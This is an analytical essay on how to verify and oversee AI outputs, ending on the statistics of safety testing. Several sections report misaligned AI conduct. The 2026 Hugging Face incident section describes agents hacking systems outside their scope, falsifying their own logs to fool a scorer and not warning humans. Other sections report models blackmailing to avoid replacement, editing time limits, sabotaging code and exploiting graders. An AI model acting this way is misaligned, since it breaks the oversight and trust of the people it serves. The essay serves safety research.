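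Wentworth thought that even a modest advantage in ability would be enough. In a dispute over local policy with a few dozen much less able opponents, he would find the one or two officials whose decision mattered and persuade them. His opponents might organise a small protest, but he could ignore it because the officials would ignore it too.

People in the AI industry make an objection similar to Shlegeris's, according to *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that a system would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, and that people reading its thoughts would see this. The page's first reply is that people are currently bad at reading AI systems' thoughts. Wentworth's argument would hold even if people were excellent at it. According to the post *Deep Deceptiveness*,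 another difficulty is that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts", so a search for a recognisably deceptive thought might find none even in a system that deceives people.

Shlegeris's objection does little to support checking only outputs. When a commenter asked him to clarify it, he said that a deceptive model would probably think about being deceptive but very likely wouldn't admit it. Those thoughts help overseers only if they can examine the model's internals or have some other method that doesn't rely on noticing deception in its outputs. He and Wentworth largely agree on this narrower point.

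Shah argued that a system running on computers that people oversee and can switch off would have to reject many of the easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would give it away. Something must lead it to choose a more laborious plan instead. It may reason that people would switch it off, which Shah counts as thinking about how to deceive them. Or training may have given it habits that steer it away from the easy plans, in which case overseers had a chance to see those habits form. Shah conceded that overseers might not have been clever enough to notice, and he had more sympathy for Wentworth's view of a system loose on the internet, on computers nobody oversees.

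His argument works for plans that people would resist. It doesn't apply to the fusion generator, where the model has no easier plan to reject. The user asks for a design, the model supplies one, and everyone helps to spread it. When people welcome a harmful plan, the model doesn't need to work out how to get past them.

A commenter called leogao separated cases of harm by what the system knows. The system may intend the harm, perhaps to avoid being shut down. The harm may also be a side effect that the system foresees but doesn't care about, or one that it doesn't foresee.

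| Harm | Does the system know? | What would a truthful answer reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Yes, and it tries to evade oversight | The intention |
| Foreseen side effect | Yes, but it doesn't care | The harm |
| Unforeseen side effect | No | Nothing |

Some unforeseen harm comes from negligence, meaning the system could have worked out the consequences but didn't. leogao classes the chaff flower example as this kind. Other harm would happen even if the system did its best to prevent it, and leogao considers this mostly a separate problem from alignment. Truthful answers could also create a perverse incentive. If a system expects people to shut it down once they learn the consequences of its plan, it has a reason to find plans whose harm it can't see itself, or to stop people from shutting it down.

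Another commenter, Donald Hobson, doubted that a superhuman system would overlook anything as large as human extinction, since it would have to track every consequence that might matter to its goals. Wentworth replied, "Lazy data structures," a programming term for structures whose values are computed only when the program needs them. Hobson answered that the system would have to consider extinction to tell whether it affected the system's goals. His answer is convincing for extinction but less so for smaller harms that make no difference to those goals. To the extent that he is right, more capable systems will cause more foreseen harm and less unforeseen harm, and getting a truthful answer will matter more than thinking of the question.

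### What the Hugging Face agents were thinking about

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes in unusual detail what a group of AI systems was considering as it did harm.

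OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

The transcripts suggest that the agents' main motive was more often to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work, than to find solutions. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early account in The Decoder, said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records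 of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

By then the agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their exercises. They thought this wasn't enough, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Because they believed it did check, they looked for ways to fool it, and that search led to the attack.

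The agents in this case did consider the harm. They often recognised that what they were doing was unintended, and one reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" before deciding to continue. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, which it considered social engineering. In leogao's terms, the agents intended the break-in as a means to an end, and someone reading their reasoning at the time would have found plenty to worry about. This evidence counts against treating the chaff flower as the typical case, at least for agents like these.

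The incident doesn't fit Shlegeris's account neatly either. The agents thought a great deal about evading automated checks. At least 20% of those in the transcripts wanted to tamper with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. When they gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, such as giving malicious files harmless-looking descriptions. Yet the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. People can evidently miss a large operation that makes little effort to hide from them. But Shlegeris's claim was about seizing enormous power, and these agents were far short of that when Hugging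 Face shut them out on 13 July.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of an internal server caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the security weakness it had found and replaced the server with a fresh copy. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating with one another again.

None of the agents in the transcripts warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and one remarked that it had no user to notify. Routine questions of the kind Shlegeris proposed would have given them a chance to speak up. No one knows whether they would have answered truthfully, and the investigators couldn't query the internal model that was most involved. At one question every five minutes, 1,200 agents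 would produce 345,600 answers a day, so people would need other AI systems to read them.

The investigators ran into that problem themselves. Each transcript was extremely long, so they used about $400,000 of computing credit over six days, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". So the finding that the agents rarely thought about deceiving people depends partly on analysis that the agents' own reasoning could have skewed. Wijk and colleagues also warn that their searches could have missed a few much clearer examples. OpenAI set the scope of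 the investigation, which excluded the agents' earlier conduct in training and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

### How people review agents' work

The investigators had an obvious reason to look for trouble, but reviewers of everyday work usually start with a result that looks fine. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks like running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results. The scientists examine the outputs, logs and records of the agents' steps afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously.

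Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference. A finished plot may not reveal these problems. Passi and Singh explain that scientists trust a result partly because it came from a method that others can examine and dispute, whereas an agent improvises its procedure. Someone who delegates work to an agent therefore also lets it choose how to do the work. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When experiments ran past the time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the final result would have had little reason to ask about the time limit.

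Passi and Singh argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. They don't measure this effect, but it could plausibly lead reviewers to ask fewer questions over time. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent or take over at any point. Passi and Singh respond that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. Users also need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, and have real control over it.

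Reviewing every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Passi and Singh instead want developers to build in selected points where users can inspect or redirect the work, and employers to give reviewers enough time, authority and expertise to use them. Someone still has to choose those points in advance, and will tend to put them where they expect trouble. The laboratory was also a favourable setting for oversight, because its scientists were looking for agents' mistakes as part of their research. People who use agents just to get their work done probably look less closely.

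## The case for building safe options instead of filtering unsafe ones

How much harm gets past a reviewer depends partly on how many bad options reach her, and the delivery firm can reduce that number. Before the routing program searches for a route, the firm can delete from the program's map every road with a bridge too low for its trucks. The program then can't propose routes under those bridges, so the dispatcher doesn't have to catch them. This is *construction*, whereas *filtering* leaves the unsafe options for the checker to reject. Formal shields, which remove unsafe actions before a system chooses among the rest, are a strict version of construction.

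Suppose a share $u$ of all candidates is unsafe, and the filter passes a share $m$ of the unsafe ones and a share $a$ of the safe ones. Among the candidates that pass, the unsafe share is

$$\frac{u\,m}{u\,m+(1-u)\,a}.$$

Suppose a filter passes 5% of unsafe candidates and 98% of safe ones. If 20% of the generator's candidates are unsafe, 1.3% of those that pass are unsafe. If only 1% of its candidates are unsafe, the figure falls to 0.05%. To get the same result with the worse generator, the filter would have to pass only 0.2% of unsafe candidates instead of 5%. Improving the generator can therefore save a great deal of work on the filter.

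This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the remaining unsafe candidates are as easy to catch as the ones removed. Out of 100 candidates from the worse generator, 20 are unsafe, and the filter catches 19 of them. Suppose the firm improves the generator so that safe candidates replace exactly those 19. One candidate in 100 is now unsafe, but the filter misses it, so about 1.0% of what passes is still unsafe, hardly better than before. Construction helps most when it removes failures that the checker would have missed. Deleting low bridges achieves little if the dispatcher always looks up bridge heights, but deleting roads that pass a school would achieve more because she never checks for schools.

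### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to letting an advanced AI system look for harmful options, even if a barrier would stop them all. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that the system and its operators should, by design, never come into conflict. Under this rule, developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt people, even if they expect it to find none.

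Suppose developers don't want a system to use the internet. They could disconnect its computers, but the system might still search for a way to get online, and their plan would depend on that search failing. They would have to block every method, including ones they had never imagined. The entry mentions a system that produces mobile-phone signals by varying how it accesses its own memory, and one that persuades its operators to let it out. It adds that these methods no longer count as unexpected because somebody has already described them.

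Under Yudkowsky's rule, developers should first build a system that wouldn't try to do anything on the internet even if it had access, then keep it disconnected anyway in case they have made a mistake. The entry compares this barrier to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no plant's operating plan includes a meltdown.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the rule. Developers can *direct* a system, so that it has the right goals in some area and nobody would mind if its searches there succeeded. Or they can *limit* it, so that it doesn't think or act in areas where they haven't finished aligning it. *Opposing* a system means assuming it would do harm if it could and trying to stop it. Filtering outputs is a form of opposition, which Yudkowsky accepts only as a fallback.

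If developers rely on filtering, they expect the filter to catch things. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a catch should astonish them because it means one of their assumptions was false, and they should find out which one. OpenAI fell short of that standard after its agents caused the server outage of July 2026. It repaired the server but evidently didn't remove whatever led the agents to look for a way to communicate.

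Yudkowsky's rule is hard to follow because a harmful search can begin as part of a harmless one. An agent can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee will, by default, include ways to avoid being switched off. The entry describes several fixes and the new problem each one creates. If developers make the agent want to have an off switch, it still won't want anyone to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people wish to press it, it has a reason to influence what people wish. If they make it want to shut down once somebody presses the switch, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee.

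Developers could instead try to build an agent that never thinks about the switch, but an agent that learns to explain the world accurately will tend to form some idea of the switch because it exists. The entry calls putting the principle into practice a "major open problem". The principle is easier to apply to a route planner, because the map lists every road the program can consider and the firm can delete roads from it, whereas an agent that can write and run its own programs has no comparable map.

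### Planners that aim for a good grade

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a common design for an AI planner, in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them, creates the kind of conflict that Yudkowsky warns against. For example, developers who want as many diamonds as possible might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train an actor whose goal is to find the plan with the highest score. Even if the training works perfectly, the actor's goal is a high score, not diamonds. A plan could earn that score by producing many diamonds or by causing the grader to overestimate how many it will produce. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*.

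Turner doesn't think a better grader would solve the problem. Even if the grader consisted of people who spent 5,000 years thinking about each plan before writing down a number, the actor could choose from an enormous number of plans, and he expects that some would impair the people's thinking and make them write down a huge number. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as the one it grades.

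The danger grows with the amount of search. In *best-of-n* selection, a generator produces $n$ candidates and the system uses the one with the highest score. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is dangerous, and the grader mistakenly scores the dangerous ones above everything else. The system then picks a dangerous candidate whenever at least one turns up, which happens with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}.$$

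The chance that the best option is dangerous is 0.1% for the best of 10, 9.5% for the best of 1,000 and 63% for the best of 10,000. The generator and the grader are the same in all three cases, but a trial that used the best of 10 would probably find nothing dangerous. Under these assumptions, the best of 1,000,000, the number of alignment ideas Leike considered, would almost certainly be dangerous.

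These figures depend on the dangerous candidates getting the highest scores. If they got average scores, more search would make the system less likely to pick one. Decision theorists call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. When every estimate contains some error, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. Turner doesn't consider the curse serious in everyday choices. Someone choosing among three research projects may underrate the best one because he was in a bad mood when he considered it, but that mistake won't be fatal.

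Turner illustrates his alternative with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well. At first, both versions of the son act the same. As the son who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he starts exploiting his mother's crush on the gym teacher, which leads her to overrate plans that involve spending time near the teacher. The other son has no reason to do this. He can still misjudge a plan, but he isn't looking for plans that he would misjudge. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner's follow-up post, concludes that such values don't have to withstand a determined attack, because they guide the search for plans and are not its target. Much human planning seems to work like this, since people choose among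 a few ordinary options and rarely consider monstrous ones.

Turner's criticism is about what the finished system values. He doesn't object to using grades during training, which might produce a system that values diamonds rather than grades. But someone still has to find training that does this, and Rohin Shah's main objection was that the attempt can go wrong too. The mother might end up with a boy who has almost the right values. For example, he might value challenging work, and so keep enrolling in harder courses and getting worse marks. Developers who mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward the system for making pictures, and it would learn to value those. Shah also said that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety depends on how the system came up with them.

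Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People can truly love their mothers without all loving them in the same, correct way. But a single plan that the grader badly overrates can ruin a planner that considers every possible plan. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but he thought graders don't have to be either, as long as they are good enough that the actor can't exploit their errors. He also worried about larger mistakes than Turner had in mind, such as wanting pictures instead of diamonds.

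According to another comment in the discussion, a system that wants good grades is safe only as long as an outside restraint works, and the system has no wish to keep it working. The reply was that people often don't know what they want an AI system to want, but may be able to describe a process they would like it to follow, and a grader is better suited to following such a process. Both sides accepted that neither design was obviously more promising.

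Turner is right that a system that searches hard for good grades needs an exceptionally good grader. Shah's objection shows that instilling values doesn't remove the need for checking. Developers have to find out whether training gave the system the intended values, and if they can judge only by its behaviour, they still have to check its outputs.

### Building something along with its explanation

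Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) is about how engineers come to trust what they make. In *search*, which includes machine learning, engineers write down an objective, let a computer try a huge number of candidates, and keep the one that scores best. In *design*, engineers start from materials they understand and build in small steps. They repeatedly divide their work into parts with simple, accurate explanations, so that they can use each part without remembering its details. A programmer who uses a database, for instance, needs to know that it will return what she stored, but not where in memory it keeps the data.

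Flint imagines that lives depend on a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest. A neural network trained for the task passes every test, but in use it may receive longer lists or larger numbers than any in the tests. Flint wouldn't rely on it without taking it apart and working out what each piece does. If he wrote a sorting program himself, he could understand each step as he added it. Regulators also want more than test results for complicated machines. Flint says the US aviation authority approves a new aircraft partly on the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

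A builder can ignore any design he doesn't understand, even one that would work, but a checker often has to assess whatever arrives. One commenter in the debate over Wentworth's views on verification gave the example of programmers, who often find it easier to write their own code than to validate someone else's. When they write code, they can stick to methods they know, but the code they review may use tricks they have never seen.

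Christiano suggests that the checker send back anything she can't judge, which would give her some of the same freedom. But if the generator doesn't aim for clarity, she may have to send back almost everything. Flint points out that the vast majority of valid computer programs are incomprehensible, so someone who went through them one by one would read a great many before finding one she could understand. He also doubts that engineers can easily add an explanation afterwards. In one study he reviews, researchers trained a network for medical diagnosis so that a simple decision tree could approximate its answers. The tree agreed with the network on about 85 to 90% of test cases, but even in those cases it didn't show how the network worked.

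Design has its own weaknesses. In Flint's record of about five hours spent writing a small program, an online service kept returning an error code that usually means "access forbidden". He assumed that his login was at fault and spent some time trying to fix it, but the service also returned that code for projects that didn't exist yet. He had to test different projects and compare the replies to correct his understanding. An accurate explanation can also leave out something important. Wentworth's fusion generator could come with a complete account of how every part works, without any mention of bombs.

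The most serious objection is that search has been far more successful than design in AI. Flint concedes that nobody knew how to design a program that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, although search had already produced one. Today's language models come from search on a much larger scale. Search also improves as computers get faster, while design advances only as fast as people can think. Flint proposes automating design, so that computers produce explanations along with the things they build, but he says nobody knows how to do this.

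The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's work gives this approach some support. She argues that engineers could replace most opaque models with readable ones that are about as accurate, because many models usually perform almost equally well on a limited set of data. For example, she studies short lists of if-then rules, including one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Such lists are still far from a readable system that can write software or answer any question a user types.

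### Checking each step

Developers can keep the generator they have and check each output step by step as the generator produces it. Suppose an output has 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time. If developers check only finished outputs, each has a $(1/2)^{20}$ chance of being acceptable, so the generator has to produce about a million outputs on average to get an acceptable one. If the checker can reject a bad step at once and request another, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole output takes about 40 tries.

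Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, prove the general version of this result. Their generator writes random strings of $D$ zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Counting each symbol as one draw, the expected numbers are

$$D\cdot 2^{D}\ \text{ for checking whole strings},\qquad 2D\ \text{ for checking each symbol}.$$

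For $D=20$, that is about 21 million draws compared with 40. Step-by-step checking is still a kind of filtering, but it comes close to construction because the generator never continues from a step that the checker has rejected.

The result assumes a perfect *process verifier*, a checker that always correctly determines whether an unfinished output can still become acceptable. Such a verifier may be extremely hard to build, like the perfect safety filter that detects every dead end in advance. Botta and colleagues discuss the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. As with a sudoku, a solution is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A perfect process verifier would have to determine whether a partial choice can still be completed, which requires solving the hard problem. The count of 40 draws by the generator does not include this work.

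Botta and colleagues also tested process verifiers that they trained on examples. They had a small language model complete 10,000 strings of brackets with openings unlike those in its training data. The model made 240 errors on average on its own, and about 179 with a verifier that could make it erase the last four symbols and try again, up to four times per string. They then asked CodeLlama, a model that writes code, for test cases for a simple function. With a verifier, the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%, a gain not much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the lower figure. When they replaced the verifier's scores with random numbers, the share was 66.3%, which suggests that rewriting alone helps very little.

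The verifiers in these experiments used the generator's own internal representation of the text. They therefore take little compute to train, but they can't use any distinction that the representation leaves out. More generally, checking each step doesn't help a checker detect the kinds of problems it already misses in finished outputs. If the dispatcher doesn't consider schools when she reviews a finished route, she won't consider them when she approves the route turn by turn.

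Errors can also build up over many steps. If 1% of the steps that a checker accepts contain a serious fault, and the faults are independent, then $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of 20-step outputs contain at least one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues found in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can grow into catastrophic failures under standard methods. Their method sometimes returns at random to an earlier point in the text, guided by both the verifier and the language model, and they prove that it is more robust to such errors. Going back helps the generator escape from a bad path, but nothing steers it away from a harmful output that the verifier accepts at every step.

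A step-by-step checker can even make near misses more common. In another example from Botta and colleagues, every string of zeros and ones is acceptable except the one that is all ones. The checker doesn't intervene before the last symbol, because a zero at the end would still make the string acceptable. If every symbol so far is a one, the checker forces the last to be a zero. The string closest to breaking the rule therefore appears twice as often as any other. This does no harm if the rule is exactly right, but it is worrying if the rule is slightly too permissive.

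### Does safer training carry over to new situations?

With language models, developers mainly change what the generator produces by training it further. This can make harmful outputs rarer, but it can't rule them out the way deleting a road from a map rules out routes that use it. It is also unclear whether the improvement extends to situations unlike those in training. Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models.

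In one test, the model is an email agent at a company. The emails it reads show that the company may replace it, and it has an opportunity to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an employee or leaking confidential data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

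A perfect score could mean that a model has become safer in general, or only that it has learned to behave well in this kind of test. Anthropic researchers deliberately produced something close to the second result by training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model behaved harmfully less often in the test, but did no better on separate automated audits that the training hadn't covered. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The delivery firm had the same problem when it removed only the bad routes that its filter would have caught anyway.

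Other training carried over better. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and on fiction about AI systems that behave admirably. The models' behaviour improved even though this material looked nothing like the test. In a related experiment, Anthropic added a stage called model spec midtraining, which teaches a model about its behavioural specification before the usual fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on simple, single-exchange conversations then improved behaviour in the email test. That test involves long documents and tool use, and the model has to notice for itself that it could misbehave.

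These results suggest that training can teach a model more than a set of responses to familiar prompts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make the generator itself safer. They fit Turner's hope that developers can instil values, but they don't settle his dispute with Shah, because the researchers judged the models by tests and audits, and a model with *almost* the right values might do well on both.

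Later in 2026, after the progress on blackmail, Anthropic looked for harmful behaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces. In some cases, leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, or coached whistleblowers. The researchers were searching for failures, so the cases don't show how often models do these things in ordinary use, but they are evidence that good results on the original blackmail test can't replace tests of other situations.

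Anthropic has also studied a method closer to what Yudkowsky calls limiting. It keeps knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses in separate modules of a language model, and developers can switch those modules off. A model that lacks the knowledge to make a weapon can't use it in any search, whatever its values are. But developers have to decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and the user who asked for a fusion generator would probably not have thought to switch off the model's knowledge of physics.

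## The case for certifying only what the tests can measure

Recent Claude models have a clean record in Anthropic's blackmail test, but how much that shows depends on how many times Anthropic ran the test. A model that resorts to blackmail one time in fifty would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten runs without doing so, and almost no chance of getting through a thousand. People who take a statistical view of safety testing therefore argue that a clean test supports a claim about how often a system causes harm, under assumptions that testers can write down, and that developers shouldn't claim more.

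### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. All $n$ trials then come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the worst failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

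$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The dispatcher's two hundred clean routes give a bound of 1.5%, so the program could still be sending three trucks in every two hundred down a bad road. The bound means that if the failure rate were any higher, two hundred clean routes would have been less than 5% likely. It doesn't mean that the program has a 95% chance of being at least this safe, because that chance also depends on what the firm knew before the test.

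Medical statisticians described the rule in 1983, for drug trials and similar studies in which nothing had gone wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies it to AI. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the exact upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174.

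That bound is far too loose for rare harms. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 100,000 would pass a 520-prompt test 99.5% of the time, and testers would need about 300,000 prompts with no harmful answers to lower the bound to that rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rare failures still matter because people send language models billions of queries a day.

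| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts come out clean | Clean prompts needed for a 95% bound at this rate | Failures per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | over 99.99% | about 3 billion | 1 |

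To support a claim that a system will fail no more than once on average in $N$ uses, a developer would need about $3N$ test queries without a failure. For a claim about one day of use, that means three days' worth of queries. Tests before release are nearly always much smaller than the use that follows.

The last column applies one failure rate to every query, which is too pessimistic if the rate was measured on harmful requests that most users never send. If one query in a thousand resembles the requests in AdvBench, a service with a billion queries a day receives a million such queries. A model exactly at the 0.57% bound would give about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

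The rule also requires independent trials, and benchmark prompts often come in families written from the same template. If a model refuses one member of a family, it will probably refuse the others too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

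Kaur gives an example of a report that leaves out what readers need to make this correction. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore can't use the published figures to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would face.

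Finally, the trials must resemble the use that the claim covers. A clean result puts no limit on failures under conditions absent from the test, however large $n$ is. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because they are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

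### How far one result can move the odds

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which of two failure rates is more plausible, an acceptable one, $p_s$, or an elevated one, $p_u$. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For $n$ clean prompts the ratio is

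$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

Kaur takes an elevated rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005. For 520 clean prompts, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would therefore lower the probability that the model is unsafe only slightly after a perfect score, from 50% to 44%.

If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}\approx 1.54,$$

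and the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 50% to 61%. One failure therefore outweighs the clean sheet here. The two are equally strong when the elevated rate is about 0.00133, or one in 750. For rarer harms a single failure is the stronger evidence, and for more common harms the clean sheet is.

Kaur uses the second half of this result to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At an elevated rate of 1%, a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread because both results favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, a model would fail about five times at the elevated rate and two or three times at the acceptable rate, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. Only when the elevated rate is between about 0.133%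 and 0.27% does one failure favour the elevated rate and still provide weaker evidence than no failures.

Both hypotheses also allow some failures. If the claim is that a model *cannot* produce a certain output, one reproducible failure nearly refutes it, while testing that finds no failures hardly supports it.

Kaur calls the most that any one result can move the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. On a fixed benchmark no result favours safety more than a clean sheet, so $\Lambda_0$ sets the ceiling for evidence of safety. Rescoring or combining the same results can't raise it. Suppose a developer wants the likelihood ratio to be no higher than $\tau$. If the acceptable rate is $r$ times the elevated one, the number of clean prompts must be at least

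$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

The right $\tau$ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. If the acceptable rate is again half the elevated rate, the developer needs 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1 in 100, about 9,200 for 1 in 1,000, and about 921,000 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

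That budget is only an assumption. Angell and colleagues collected over three million responses from each of five models, but they used only 313 different prompts, so they had far fewer than three million independent tests of how a model handles new requests. Generating responses has become cheap, but finding enough different situations and judging the responses accurately is harder.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

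Red-teamers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that made the model misbehave. Kaur argues that this figure can't show how much a failed attack is worth as evidence of safety. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If the attack fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

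Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark on which unsafe models give harmful outputs at a rate of 0.001 and safe ones at 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. Now suppose the attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because the graders count borderline answers as harmful. Five failed attacks then cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than one failure of the first attack. If an attack works equally well on both kinds of model, its failures don't change the odds.

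These rates are only illustrative. To measure $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a model they know to be unsafe in the relevant way. The delivery firm could likewise plant a version of the routing program that ignores bridge heights and count how often the trial exposes it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because testers would need models they already know to be safe enough. If the model under test recognises the test and behaves better as a result, a rate measured on the reference model will make the test look more discriminating than it is.

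Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over from the first.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting a bound on one. If a developer halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a 520-prompt benchmark will detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

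### One failure in a billion hours

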